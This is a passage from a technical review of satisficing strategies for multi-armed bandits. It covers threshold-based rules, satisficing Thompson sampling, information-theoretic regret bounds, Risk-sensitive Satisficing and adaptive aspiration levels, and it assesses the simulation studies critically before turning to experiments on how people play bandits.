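The theorems also treat reward above the threshold as neither good nor bad. Michel and colleagues say that there is no benefit in overfulfilling S, and their measure does not penalise it either. Other formulations make the surplus valuable. In conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent must stay near or above a baseline while it searches for the best arm. No result in this group covers the opposite case, in which too much reward is harmful.

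That omission affects how the rules behave. Simple-Sat plays the arm with the highest average among those that pass. SAT-UCB may choose any of them, but the version that worked best in its designers' tests prefers the arm whose confidence interval lies mostly above S, which favours arms well above the threshold. SELECT takes its candidates from a maximising algorithm and, with the three arms, can accept the 0.8 arm two stages before the 0.6 arm. All three have a proved limit on how far the agent's reward will fall short, but none on how far it will overshoot, and their designs tend to push it upwards.

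## What can be proved about settling for a nearly optimal arm

An agent with a fixed threshold knows before the first round what counts as good enough, but many agents have no such threshold. For example, a website that chooses among a million advertisements to earn revenue has no set target, and it can't try them all. Russo and Van Roy argue that such an agent should often settle for an arm that isn't the best, because it can lose more reward searching for the best arm than it gains by finding it.

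Their argument depends on time, which enters through a discount factor α between 0 and 1. Counting rounds from zero, they multiply the loss in round t by αᵗ:

discounted regret = expected value of Σₜ αᵗ · (best mean − reward in round t)

With α = 0.99, a loss in round 100 counts about 37% as much as a loss at the start, and the weights of all rounds add up to 1/(1 − α) = 100. An agent that loses 0.2 in every round therefore has a discounted regret of 20.

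Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, an earlier version of the work, that discounting can represent uncertainty about how long a task will last, as well as impatience. For example, if a user of a recommendation service has a 1% chance of leaving after each recommendation, the discounted regret at α = 0.99 is the expected total regret over the user's stay, which lasts 100 recommendations on average.

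### The price of searching and the price of settling

The clearest case is again the noiseless bandit with very many arms and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the number of arms is infinite, Thompson sampling never plays the same arm twice. Each new arm gives a reward of ½ on average, so the agent falls short of the best possible reward, 1, by an average of ½ in every round. Its discounted regret is 1/(2(1 − α)), which is 50 at α = 0.99.

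An agent that keeps the first arm paying at least 1 − ε has a discounted regret of at most

1/(2ε) + ε/(2(1 − α))

The first term is the regret from searching, which takes about 1/ε tries that lose about ½ each. The second is the regret from settling. The arm the agent keeps yields between 1 − ε and 1, so it falls short by ε/2 on average in every later round. Widening the tolerance reduces the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest at ε = √(1 − α), where it equals 1/√(1 − α). At α = 0.99 the best tolerance by this formula is 0.1, and the regret is at most 10, with 5 from each term. At α = 0.9999, Thompson sampling loses 5,000 and the satisficing agent at most 100.

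### Satisficing with noisy rewards

When rewards are noisy, the agent can't see directly whether an arm is within ε of the best. Satisficing Thompson sampling, which Russo and Van Roy developed for this case, relies on random draws, as ordinary Thompson sampling does. With a finite number of arms, the agent does the following in each round:

1. It draws a plausible mean for every arm from its current beliefs.
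2. It goes through the arms that it has already tried, in the order in which it first tried them, and looks for one whose draw is within the tolerance of the highest draw.
3. It plays the earliest such arm, or an untried arm if it finds none.

The agent plays each arm with roughly the probability that it is the first good-enough arm, given the data so far. Aiming for the first one matters because there may be hundreds of good-enough arms, and an agent that spread its plays over all of them would learn little about any of them. With a tolerance of zero, the method is ordinary Thompson sampling.

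Russo and colleagues compared the two methods on four problems with 250 arms each. They ran every problem for 500 rounds and averaged the results over 5,000 simulations, drawing new arms each time.

| How the arms' means arise | Noise in each reward | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | None | 0.05 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Reward is 1 or 0 | 0.05 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Normal, variance 1 | 0.5 |
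| Weighted sums of 250 unknown quantities | Normal, variance 2 | 1.0 |

In all four simulated problems, the loss per round fell faster in the early rounds under the satisficing method. However, each problem was designed so that a nearly optimal arm would be far easier to find than the best one. The simulations therefore show that the advantage can persist despite noise, but not how often real problems have this structure.

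Russo and Van Roy added a test closer to the advertising example. Each of 400 advertisements had an effect of its own and two yes-or-no features whose effects it shared with many others. Over 50 rounds without noise, the satisficing method averaged a reward of 1.21 per round across 2,000 runs, compared with 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A satisficing agent that ignored the shared features averaged 0.79, so much of the gain came from combining a modest target with what one advertisement reveals about others.

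### How much the agent has to learn

To explain these results in general, Russo and Van Roy measure how much information it takes to identify an arm, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If each of K arms is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log K nats. This is about 13.8 nats for a million arms, and it grows without limit as K grows.

The first arm within ε of the top takes much less. With a very large number of arms and ε = 0.1, this is the first arm in the list with probability 10%, the second with probability 9%, the third with probability 8.1%, and so on. Identifying it takes

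−[(1 − ε) · log(1 − ε) + ε · log ε] / ε

nats, or about 3.25, and adding more arms doesn't change the figure. Even a tolerance of 0.01 needs only about 5.6 nats.

The general name for this quantity is the mutual information between the target arm and the arms' means. It measures how much knowing the means would reduce the agent's uncertainty about which arm is the target. Here the means completely determine the target, so the mutual information equals the initial uncertainty. If the target also depends partly on chance, the mutual information is smaller, because knowing the means would leave some uncertainty about the target.

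Information also has a price, since the agent gets it by playing arms that may be poor. Russo and Van Roy express the price as an information ratio, Γ. For a single round, this is the square of the agent's expected shortfall from the target arm, divided by the information that the round provides about the target. They average it over rounds, with less weight on later ones, and prove that for any rule and any target arm

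discounted regret ≤ (target's expected shortfall from the best mean) / (1 − α) + √(Γ · I / (1 − α²))

where I is the mutual information. The two terms are again a price of settling and a price of searching. The proof works like a budget. Over the whole task, the agent can't gain more than I nats about the target, because after that there is nothing left to learn about it. If Γ is small, a round with a large shortfall must also provide a lot of information, so the budget allows only a few such rounds.

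The formula is very general, but its bounds can be loose. For infinitely many arms with uniform means, noisy rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, the published bounds on Γ and I give a regret bound of nearly 150 at α = 0.99, although no rule can lose more than 100 there because rewards lie between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9999 the bound is about 2,400, which is less than half of what Thompson sampling loses. With this tolerance, the theorem guarantees an advantage only in tasks that last thousands of rounds.

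Part of the looseness is unavoidable in a bound that covers every set of arms. Russo and Van Roy construct a problem in which most arms are slightly too poor to be acceptable, a small fraction are acceptable and almost none are the best. In this problem, every rule's regret relative to an acceptable arm is as large as their bound, up to logarithmic factors. Problems with uniformly distributed means seem to be easier. For a task of T rounds without discounting, the bound corresponds to regret of order T^(2/3), but in simulations of up to about 36,000 rounds the regret grew only as √T. The simulations used a tolerance of 3/√T, and Russo and Van Roy say they chose the 3 somewhat arbitrarily. They leave proving √T growth as an open question.

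### Letting the agent choose its own target

The bound holds for every possible target, so we can look for the best one. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the solution to a similar problem in compression, which is to find the fewest bits that can describe a picture with at most a given average error. Russo and Van Roy replace the picture with the arms' means, the description with the choice of an arm, and the error with lost reward. Their rate-distortion function R(D) is the least information about the means that lets an agent choose an arm with an expected loss of at most D.

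R(D) can be small even if identifying the best arm would take infinite information. Suppose each arm is described by p known numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Then R(D) has an upper bound that depends on p and D but not on the number of arms.

The comparison with compression is limited because every bit takes the same effort to send, whereas learning some facts about a bandit means giving up more reward than learning others. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021) stress this difference in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*. For a learning agent, information is only a means to reward, so each piece has to be worth the reward given up to learn it.

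In Russo and Van Roy's method, a designer still has to define the satisficing arm by hand. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, leave this to the agent, which looks for the target that minimises

information needed to identify the target + β · (expected squared shortfall from the best arm)

The designer sets only β, the weight on quality. In each round the agent then does the following:

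1. It draws a sample of possible sets of means from its current beliefs (64 sets in the experiments).
2. For each set, it gives every arm the same probability of being the target.
3. It averages each arm's probability over all the sets. It then makes the arm's new probability in each set proportional to this average times exp(−β × the arm's squared shortfall in that set), and repeats the step until the result settles.
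4. It picks one of the sets at random and plays an arm drawn from that set's probabilities.

The repeated step is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard tool of information theory. It favours arms that do fairly well in many of the sets, because the agent can aim for such an arm without learning which set is the true one. The agent plays at random when β is near zero and approaches Thompson sampling as β grows. Arumugam and Van Roy prove a regret bound with the same two parts as before, each roughly doubled, even though the target can now change in every round.

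They tested the method on bandits with up to 250 arms, uniform means, and either win-or-lose or normally distributed rewards. With many values of β, the agent found a good arm in fewer rounds than it would have needed to find the best one. With some values, it found even the best arm sooner than Thompson sampling did. They argue that when the tolerance is smaller than the gap between the two best arms, the agent still ends up at the best arm but has an easier target along the way.

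That result is less secure than the first because it averages only 10 runs and uses values of β selected for their success after many were tried, while Thompson sampling had no comparable setting to adjust. A version that sets β automatically found the best of 50 arms much sooner with win-or-lose rewards, but gained little with normally distributed ones.

### When the advantage disappears

Settling for a nearly optimal arm saves little information when there are few arms. Identifying the best of three arms takes at most log 3, or about 1.1, nats of information, and Thompson sampling soon identifies it unless the arms are nearly equal.

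A long task has the same effect if the number of arms is finite. In the noiseless problem with 250 arms, Thompson sampling makes at most 250 first tries, each with an average regret of about ½, so its total undiscounted regret levels off at no more than about 130. A satisficing agent with a tolerance of 0.05 loses only about 10 while searching, but then typically loses a little over 0.02 in every later round. On this rough calculation, it has lost more than Thompson sampling by about round 5,000. With infinitely many arms this never happens, and the satisficing agent's relative advantage keeps growing as α approaches 1. The comparison therefore depends on the number of arms relative to the number of rounds that count.

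A designer who knows how long the task will last can avoid the loss by choosing a smaller tolerance. In Arumugam and Van Roy's bound for tasks without discounting, the weight β is proportional to the number of rounds, so their agent comes closer to Thompson sampling as the task gets longer.

Very short tasks leave no time to search. For infinitely many arms, the two formulas for discounted regret both give 2 at α = 0.75, which corresponds to an average task length of four rounds. For smaller α, the bound guarantees no advantage.

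The arms also have to be largely unrelated. If similar arms have similar means, as with prices on a continuous scale, each play gives information about neighbouring arms. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) uses rate-distortion arguments to bound the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling in such problems, even with infinitely many arms. The nearly optimal target appears only in the proof, and the agent still aims for the best arm.

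### A better way to maximise

These results all score agents by reward, so they show that satisficing can be a better way to maximise reward, not that maximising is the wrong goal. The best mean doesn't depend on what the agent does, so minimising discounted regret is the same as maximising discounted reward, as Russo and colleagues note. In the example with infinitely many arms and α = 0.99, an agent could earn at most 100. Thompson sampling earns 50, and the satisficing agent earns at least 90.

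The rule that earns the most in that example keeps an arm as soon as its payment c is worth as much as trying another arm and then keeping the better of the two. Setting these equal gives c = (1 + αc²)/2, so the cutoff is (1 − √(1 − α))/α, or about 0.909 at α = 0.99. This maximising rule therefore also stops at the first good-enough arm. Its regret is about 9.09, compared with 9.13 for a tolerance of 0.1. The cutoff works like the acceptance price of Simon's house seller, but here it follows from the aim of earning as much as possible.

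Thompson sampling does badly because it ignores how much time is left, but some maximising methods take this into account. Russo and Van Roy cite Wang and colleagues, who discard all but a limited number of arms at the start and then run an ordinary maximising algorithm on the rest. In the same example, an agent that picks 14 arms at random, tries each once and then keeps the best has a regret of about 12.4. Most of the improvement on a regret of 50 therefore comes from limiting the search, which an agent can do without deciding what counts as good enough. Russo and Van Roy quote Simon's Nobel lecture, in which he counted as satisficing both finding the optimum for a simplified world and finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one.

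A limited target can be useful even to an agent that always wants more reward. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) defines the "bit-equivalent" of a reward level as the least information an agent needs to reach it. With K arms, this is never more than log K. With infinitely many independent arms whose means come from the same distribution, its average over T rounds is at most log T, so over a million rounds the average is at most 13.8 nats.

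They then construct a bandit in which there is always more useful information to learn. Each action turns on a finite number of switches from an infinite row, and each switch changes the reward by its own unknown amount. About one switch in six increases the reward and the rest reduce it. Thompson sampling can't choose an action at all, because its draws always contain infinitely many switches that look helpful. A variant that pursues a sequence of limited targets, each only a step towards the next, keeps finding better actions.

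Russo and Van Roy's method also differs from fixed thresholds in why the agent settles. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies agents with a given aspiration level and excludes Russo and Van Roy's method from its comparison as incomparable. If someone points out a better arm, an agent whose present arm already meets its threshold has no reason to switch, but an agent that settled only to save time does, because it no longer has to search for that arm.

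## Simulated comparisons and the setting of the aspiration level

A constant bound on satisficing regret may become an advantage only after more rounds than a real task lasts. Researchers have therefore used simulated arms to compare how much the rules lose in tasks of ordinary length. The satisficing rules have mostly lost less. In nearly all of these simulations, however, the experimenters knew the arms' means when they chose the aspiration level, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

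### Four arms and a threshold of 0.7

In simulations by Michel and colleagues, SAT-UCB did better than standard bandit algorithms at reaching a threshold and also worked well as an ordinary maximising rule. Shinriki and colleagues note that the method Reverdy and colleagues had designed for the same purpose did worse than SAT-UCB+ in those simulations.

Feng and colleagues ran a wider comparison, using four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.7, and tasks of 500 to 7,000 rounds. They averaged the satisficing regret over 5,000 runs. They tested SELECT-BoBW, the version of SELECT for a finite number of arms, once with Thompson sampling as its search method and once with UCB. They compared it with ordinary Thompson sampling, satisficing Thompson sampling, SAT-UCB, SAT-UCB+ and Phased Exploration. Garivier and colleagues designed Phased Exploration for an agent that knows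 the best arm's mean, but Feng and colleagues gave it the threshold instead.

SELECT-BoBW had the lowest satisficing regret when it used Thompson sampling. When it used UCB, its regret was about the same as that of SAT-UCB and slightly higher than that of SAT-UCB+, but still lower than that of Thompson sampling on its own. Phased Exploration had the highest regret. The regret of SELECT-BoBW, SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+ barely grew after 2,500 rounds, while that of both forms of Thompson sampling kept growing.

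The ranking is better evidence than the flat curves. If the rewards are 0 or 1, the Lai–Robbins limit implies that Thompson sampling's satisficing regret in this problem must eventually grow as about 2.3 · log T. At that rate, regret increases by only 2.4 between rounds 2,500 and 7,000, so a simulation of this length can hardly distinguish slow growth from none. The proofs, rather than the simulation, show that the regret of SELECT and SAT-UCB stays constant.

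The test also gave satisficing Thompson sampling little chance to benefit from accepting a near-best arm. Its tolerance was 0.1, the distance from the best mean to the threshold, so only the best arm was within tolerance. Its target was therefore the same arm as in ordinary Thompson sampling.

Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison with an unreachable threshold of 1.5, measuring standard regret. SELECT-BoBW with Thompson sampling did about as well as Thompson sampling alone, and both versions of SELECT-BoBW beat SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+. The regret of Phased Exploration grew in proportion to the number of rounds. However, if no reward can exceed 1, no arm's average can reach 1.5. A threshold of 0.85 would have been a harder test, because a few lucky rewards could then lift the average of an arm above the threshold even though its true mean was below it.

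A further experiment varied the threshold from 0.62 to 0.78 in steps of 0.01, with 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds at each level. SELECT-BoBW with Thompson sampling had the lowest satisficing regret at every level except 0.78, where Phased Exploration did better. All these thresholds lie between the two highest means, 0.6 and 0.8, so only the 0.8 arm ever passed. An agent could therefore satisfice only by finding the best arm, which is also what a maximiser tries to do. None of the four-arm tests used a threshold such as 0.5, where an agent could save effort by not distinguishing the 0.6 arm from the 0.8 arm.

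Another test on the same four arms measured how often large losses occurred. SELECT-LITE, the version designed to make very large losses rare, has a setting ζ, and a higher ζ guarantees that the probability of a large loss falls faster. Over 10,000 runs, though, ζ = 0.1 produced fewer large losses than ζ = 0.4. Feng and colleagues explain that with ζ = 0.1 the stages lengthen quickly at the start, so the agent usually finds a good arm within one or two stages, whereas with ζ = 0.4 it goes through many short stages and their losses add up. Both settings had a lower average satisficing regret than Thompson sampling.

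### Prices and other large sets of options

Three further tests by Feng and colleagues include many options that are good enough, so they come closer to the conditions that seem to suit satisficing best. The share of good-enough options can be calculated from the reward formulas.

| Options | Best mean reward | Threshold | Share that pass | Maximising rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 0 to 1, with a single peak | 1 | 0.3 | 42% | An algorithm for concave rewards |
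| Points in a square, with good rewards around one spot | 1 | 0.5 | 6% | UCB on a grid of points |
| Avocado prices from $0 to $4 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 26% | LinUCB, a form of UCB for linear models |

In each row, SELECT used the maximising rival as its own search method. The comparison also included SAT-UCB and SAT-UCB+, which chose from a grid of options that was finer for longer tasks, because any fixed grid can miss all the options that meet the aspiration level. Over 1,000 runs, SELECT had the lowest satisficing regret in all three problems. Its regret levelled off after about 500 rounds in the first two problems and about 3,000 in the third, while no rival's regret levelled off.

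The avocado test is less realistic than it may sound, because the agents set prices for simulated customers. Feng and colleagues fitted a straight line to 52 weeks of sales of organic avocados in New York in 2015, and the simulated customers followed this line, with random variation. Weekly demand on the line is 32,724 minus 7,678 for each dollar of the price. The threshold is a revenue of about $32,800 a week, and the maximum is about $34,900. Any price between about $1.61 and $2.65 reaches the threshold. The average weekly prices in the data ran from $1.65 to $2.34, so by this model a seller who kept to the prices already in use would have had no satisficing regret. The task is hard only because the agents start without knowing those prices and can choose any price up to $4.

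The runs with unreachable thresholds suggest another reason for caution. In these runs, SELECT had lower standard regret in all three problems than the maximising method it used for its search. Satisficing can't explain the difference, because no option ever met the threshold. Feng and colleagues attribute it to SELECT's short stages. The search method bases its uncertainty bonus on the length of a stage rather than the whole task, so it explores less, and SELECT spends more rounds on a reasonably good option. Some of SELECT's lead with reachable thresholds may have the same cause, in which case a maximising rule that explored less would narrow it.

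### Risk-sensitive Satisficing

SELECT and SAT-UCB use the aspiration level as a test that an arm passes or fails. Risk-sensitive Satisficing, or RS, which Tatsuji Takahashi and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead makes the level part of each arm's value:

value = share of past plays × (average reward − S)

In each round the agent plays the arm with the highest value. Suppose it has played one arm 10 times with an average reward of 0.5, and another arm twice with an average of 0.4. At an aspiration level of S = 0.6, the values are 10/12 × (−0.1) = −0.083 and 2/12 × (−0.2) = −0.033. The agent explores by playing the second arm, because there is less evidence against it. With the same experience but S = 0.45, the values are +0.042 and −0.008, so it stays with the first arm.

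When several arms exceed the aspiration level S, the RS agent tends to stay with the one it has played most. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give an example with S = 0.3, in which one arm has averaged 0.4 over seven plays and another 0.6 over two. Before division by the total number of plays, which doesn't affect the order, their RS values are 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the agent stays with the first arm despite its lower average. RS can therefore settle on an arm that barely exceeds S, whereas SELECT is more likely to end up on one well above it.

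Without that division, an arm's value is the sum of (reward − S) over the agent's plays of it, so each play changes the value by the arm's mean minus S, on average. If an arm's mean is 0.2 below S, its value drops by about 0.2 per play until it falls below another arm's value, and a worse arm's value drops faster. An ordinary average instead settles down as plays accumulate, which is why a greedy agent can get stuck on a poor arm.

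From this, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one arm's mean is above S, the agent eventually plays only arms with means above S. If it kept playing an arm with a mean below S, that arm's value would fall without limit and eventually drop below the value of an arm with a mean above S.

Shinriki and colleagues show that the same rule can be read as a kind of Bayesian estimate. Adding S to every arm's value leaves the order unchanged and gives

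estimate = (1 − share of plays) × S + share of plays × average reward

The agent behaves as if it started by expecting every arm to pay exactly S and corrected this guess from experience. The guess regains weight whenever the agent plays another arm, which never happens in a true Bayesian estimate. In one of their simulations, an agent with S = 0.6 alternated between a 0.2 arm and a 0.8 arm for 100 rounds and then chose freely. If its average for the 0.2 arm is accurate, its estimate of that arm is 0.4 at round 100 and, if it never plays the arm again, 0.58 at round 1,000. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting", because the estimate drifts back to the aspiration level although the agent has kept all its data.

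The drift does no harm in this example, because the abandoned arm's estimate approaches 0.6 from below while the 0.8 arm's estimate stays above 0.6. But if no arm reaches S, every neglected arm eventually looks better than the one in use, so the agent never stops switching.

### Too low, too high and in between

The three-arm problem, with means of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, shows how the aspiration level affects an RS agent. The table gives the expected regret per 1,000 rounds once the agent's behaviour has settled.

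| Aspiration level | What the agent ends up playing | Standard regret | Satisficing regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Any one of the three arms | 0, 200 or 500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Either the 0.6 or the 0.8 arm | 0 or 200 | 0 |
| 0.7 | The 0.8 arm | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | All three arms, in a fixed proportion | 136 | 336 |

An aspiration level that is too low makes the agent stop exploring early. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi point out that in the extreme case, where S = 0 and rewards are 0 or 1, the agent stays forever with the first arm that produces a win.

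If the level is too high, the agent never stops switching arms. With S = 1.0, every arm's value falls as the agent plays it, so the agent keeps moving to whichever arm has fallen least. In the long run, this equalises the values, and each arm's share of the plays is inversely proportional to its shortfall. The shortfalls here are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, so the arms get 16%, 28% and 56% of the plays. The further the level is out of reach, the closer the agent's choices are to random. At S = 0.85, it loses about 66 per 1,000 rounds compared with always playing the best arm, while at S = 10 it plays each arm about a third of the time and loses about 229.

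Between these extremes is what Shinriki and colleagues call the optimal satisfaction level, the midpoint between the two best means. At this ideal level only the best arm passes, so satisficing and maximising become the same task. For this case, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi derive a limit on standard regret that doesn't depend on the number of rounds:

standard regret < Σᵢ Δᵢ · [½ + 4σᵢ² / (gap between the two best means)²]

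The sum covers every arm except the best. Δᵢ is the distance from arm i's mean to the best mean, and σᵢ² is the larger of the reward variances of arm i and the best arm. For the three arms with S = 0.7, the limit is about 15.7. The level can lie anywhere between the two best means, not only at the midpoint, and Tamatsukuri and Takahashi say that it is also enough for the level to enter this range after a finite time and stay there.

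Their derivation isn't a complete proof. They acknowledge in a footnote that it treats the agent as if it already played the best arm almost all the time, and that it treats the numbers of plays as fixed and the trials as independent, though neither is strictly true. They warn that the limit may therefore be inaccurate, and rely on simulations to support it. In the hardest simulation, the two arms had means of 0.501 and 0.499. After a million rounds, the agent chose the better arm in nearly all of 1,000 runs, and its regret stayed below the calculated limit of about 500. The proof for Simple-Sat, a different rule, does establish that an aspiration level between the two best means makes finite regret possible.

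They also tested RS on 100 arms, with means drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and S set to the ideal level. Over 1,000 runs, RS came to choose the best arm almost every time, and did so sooner than UCB1-Tuned, a version of UCB that accounts for the variance of rewards, and an epsilon-greedy rule whose ε shrinks over time. A rule much like Simple-Sat did badly, because with 100 arms it spends many rounds choosing at random before it finds one that meets S. Setting S to the ideal level is therefore not enough to make a rule perform well, and RS uses that level much more efficiently than the simpler rule.

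### Lowering an impossible aspiration

Shinriki and colleagues compared the ideal level with an excessive one, S = 1.0. They used eight arms with rewards of 0 or 1, drew each arm's chance of a win uniformly from 0 to 1, and averaged standard regret over 1,000 runs. At the ideal level, RS and Softsatisficing, a version of RS that chooses at random but is more likely to pick better arms, both had lower regret than SAT-UCB+. At S = 1.0, the regret of both RS and Softsatisficing grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

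The two curves at S = 1.0 overlap almost completely because, when no arm passes, Softsatisficing plays each arm with a probability inversely proportional to its shortfall, and RS reaches the same proportions by switching.

RS then did better than SAT-UCB+ at S = 1.0 as well, once Shinriki and colleagues let it lower the level in the light of its results. In each round, the agent finds the arm with the best average so far. For every other arm it calculates

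level = best average + [e / (1 − e)] × (best average − other arm's average), with e = exp(−n · D)

Here n is the number of times the agent has played the other arm, and D measures how poorly a mean as high as the best average would fit that arm's results. The agent uses the highest of these levels, or its original aspiration if that is lower. As evidence against the other arms builds up, e shrinks and the level falls towards the best average.

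Suppose the original aspiration is 1.0, and the first arm has averaged 0.5 and the second 0.4, which makes D about 0.02. After two plays of the second arm, the formula gives 2.93, so the aspiration stays at 1.0. After 20 plays with the same average, the aspiration falls to 0.70, and after 100 plays to 0.52. The agent then doesn't go back to the second arm until it has played the first about 750 times.

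Shinriki and colleagues derived this formula from IMED, a rule designed to maximise reward. The adjusted agent therefore explores roughly as a maximiser would, and its original aspiration matters less and less. The theorem about finite regret doesn't cover the adjusted rule, since the aspiration level may not end up between the two best means. The formula can only lower an aspiration, so it doesn't help an agent whose level is too low.

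Shinriki and colleagues also plotted Thompson sampling, which they describe as the best-performing maximising method, but they claim an advantage for RS over SAT-UCB+, not over Thompson sampling. They say their main aim was not to show that one method is superior. Their experiment supports adjusting an excessive aspiration level, but doesn't establish that satisficing beats good maximising rules.

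### Whether the contests are fair

An agent given the ideal level has information that an ordinary maximising agent lacks. With 100 arms whose means are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the two best means are on average about 0.99 and 0.98, so the experimenter has to set the level to within about 0.01. With eight arms the averages are 0.89 and 0.78, which leaves more room for error. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi themselves describe the ideal level as a type of "cheating".

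They defend it on two grounds. An agent that knows the best mean is above 0.985 still has the difficult problem of finding which of the 100 arms has that mean. They also gave similar help to the epsilon-greedy rule by supplying the gap between the two best means and a second setting that they had tuned for this task through a long search. But UCB1-Tuned received no such help, so its defeat could be due to the rule, the missing information or both.

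A better control for a satisficing rule would be a maximising rule that is also given the aspiration level. Such rules exist, and Michel and colleagues based Simple-Sat on one by Bubeck and colleagues. When only one arm meets the aspiration level, a satisficing rule differs little from a well-informed maximising one.

Phased Exploration is the closest to such a control in the four-arm tests, but its results are hard to interpret. It did worst with a threshold of 0.7 and best with 0.78. Its design assumes that the agent knows the best mean, which was 0.8, so the lower threshold was misleading.

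Another problem is that standard regret penalises a satisficing agent for not maximising, which it was never meant to do. Shinriki and colleagues score all rules by this measure so that they can compare satisficing and maximising rules on one scale.

In the two cases tested, the choice between satisficing and standard regret makes little difference. When the aspiration level is ideal, only the best arm meets it, so both measures penalise the same plays, though by different amounts. When no arm meets the level, satisficing regret exceeds standard regret by the same amount in every round, regardless of which arm the agent plays, so the two measures rank the rules identically. They conflict only when several arms meet the level.

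Satisficing regret has the opposite bias in that situation. It counts what a maximising agent loses while searching for the best arm, but not the extra reward that this arm eventually brings. Whether the extra reward should count depends on its value to the people who set the task, which a simulation cannot determine.

The tests with prices and other large sets of options are the most informative in this respect, because many options meet the threshold and a satisficing agent doesn't need to find the best one. But when the threshold is reachable, Feng and colleagues report only satisficing regret, so their results don't show how much reward above the threshold SELECT gives up.

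### Aspirations that adapt

An agent that has no reliable source for its aspiration level could try to learn one. Gilboa and Schmeidler analysed this possibility in 1996, twenty years before RS. Their agent values an arm by adding up (reward − aspiration level) over all the times it has played that arm, which is RS without the division by total plays. Their adjustment rule is realistic, because it moves the level towards the best average reward so far, and ambitious, because it keeps the agent from being satisfied too easily. An ambitious rule can start the level very high, or it can occasionally raise the level above the best average, with these rises becoming so rare that their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero.

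A realistic aspiration level does not guarantee that the agent finds the best arm. Suppose the three arms give rewards of exactly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 every time, and the agent starts with a level of 0.5 and happens to try the 0.6 arm first. The reward exceeds the level, so the agent stays with that arm. Its level rises towards 0.6 but never exceeds it, so the agent never switches. If the agent then raises its level to 0.7, the 0.6 arm's value becomes negative, while untried arms have a value of zero. The agent therefore tries the others, finds the 0.8 arm and adjusts its level towards 0.8.

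An aspiration level that starts very high and never comes down also fails, because all the arms look almost equally bad to the agent and it plays them about equally often.

When the agent has both properties, its share of plays on the best arm approaches 100%. If ambition means a high starting level, Gilboa and Schmeidler can guarantee this only with high probability, and the level needed depends on the unknown arms. If the agent keeps raising its level from time to time, the result holds with probability 1 for any arms and any starting level. They conclude that continuing to raise the level is more important than starting with a high one.

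This guarantee is weaker than a bound on regret. An agent that raised its level in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy the condition, because the share of such rounds shrinks to zero. But it would raise its level 1,000 times in a million rounds, and each time it might go back to inferior arms for a while. Its total loss could be far greater than UCB's, even though both agents eventually play the best arm almost all the time.

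The guarantee also depends on the agent treating the arms as unrelated. *Case-based learning with different similarity functions* (2008) applies the same adjustment rule to an agent whose experience with one option affects how it values similar ones, as a seller might expect prices of $2.00 and $2.05 to do about equally well. The guarantee then no longer holds in general. With concave similarity functions, the agent ends up choosing only options at the extremes of the range. This may be because a disappointing result also lowers the value of nearby options, so the furthest ones look most promising. With a differently shaped similarity function and a modified adjustment rule, the agent again ends up choosing the best option.

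Tamatsukuri and Takahashi suggest a way to find a suitable aspiration level without adjusting it during a task. Several agents work on the same problem in parallel, each with a different aspiration level. If the agent aiming for 0.7 succeeds and the one aiming for 0.9 fails, the highest mean reward lies between those values, and a second group of agents can narrow the range.

All these methods use the aspiration level as a tool for finding the best arm, which makes sense if the level was only a guess about what the arms could offer, but less sense if it represents a need. In an example from Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, an animal has to find food about once every two days to survive, so its level has to be at least 0.5. If every feeding ground it has tried offers 0.4, lowering the level would end its search while it was still finding too little food to survive. Shinriki and colleagues accept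 that continued exploration is reasonable for an agent that cares only about reaching its goal. They offer their adjustment for cases where the goal is out of reach but a higher reward is still worth having.

An agent can also take its aspiration level from someone else. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider a parent who can choose a child's aspiration level and cares about both the child's success and the child's happiness. If the level is too high, the child is constantly frustrated and rejects good options, and if it is too low, the child accepts poor ones. In their theory, an agent's memory can also include experiences that others have described to it. Uragami and colleagues (2024) studied a group of satisficing agents that learn by sharing information, which they call social satisficing.

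An inherited level can save much exploration if the arms haven't changed. An agent that has learned that the best of the three arms has an average reward of 0.8 could pass on a level of 0.75, and a successor using RS would then have bounded regret from the start. Passing on 0.8 would be a mistake, because the best arm's value would no longer tend to rise as the successor played it. If the first agent had settled on the 0.6 arm and passed on 0.55, its successor might settle there too, with no reason to look for a better arm.

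## How people play bandits

Psychologists and economists also use bandits to study how people choose. Their experiments can show whether people search for the best arm, stop at one that is good enough, or do something else. They can't settle which goal an artificial agent should have, because they test descriptions of human behaviour.

### The strategies that fit best

For a 2025 article in *Experimental Economics*, Hudja and Woods recruited 215 American college students online and gave each of them 30 bandit problems. Each arm was a box of 1,000 red and blue tickets, and a red ticket paid $0.50. The students knew that every possible number of red tickets in a box was equally likely, and their screens showed how many tickets of each colour they had drawn from each box.

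The task had four versions, with 53 or 54 students in each. The students had either two or three boxes. A problem either lasted exactly 25 draws or had a 4% chance of ending after each draw, which also gives 25 draws on average.

In all four versions, the students chose the best box less often than a player who maximises expected winnings would. Such a player never switches boxes straight after a win, but the students switched after 6 to 10% of wins. They switched after 21 to 37% of losses, and did so less often as a problem went on. With two boxes and a random ending, the rate of switching after a loss fell from 33% in the first ten rounds to 11% after round 25.

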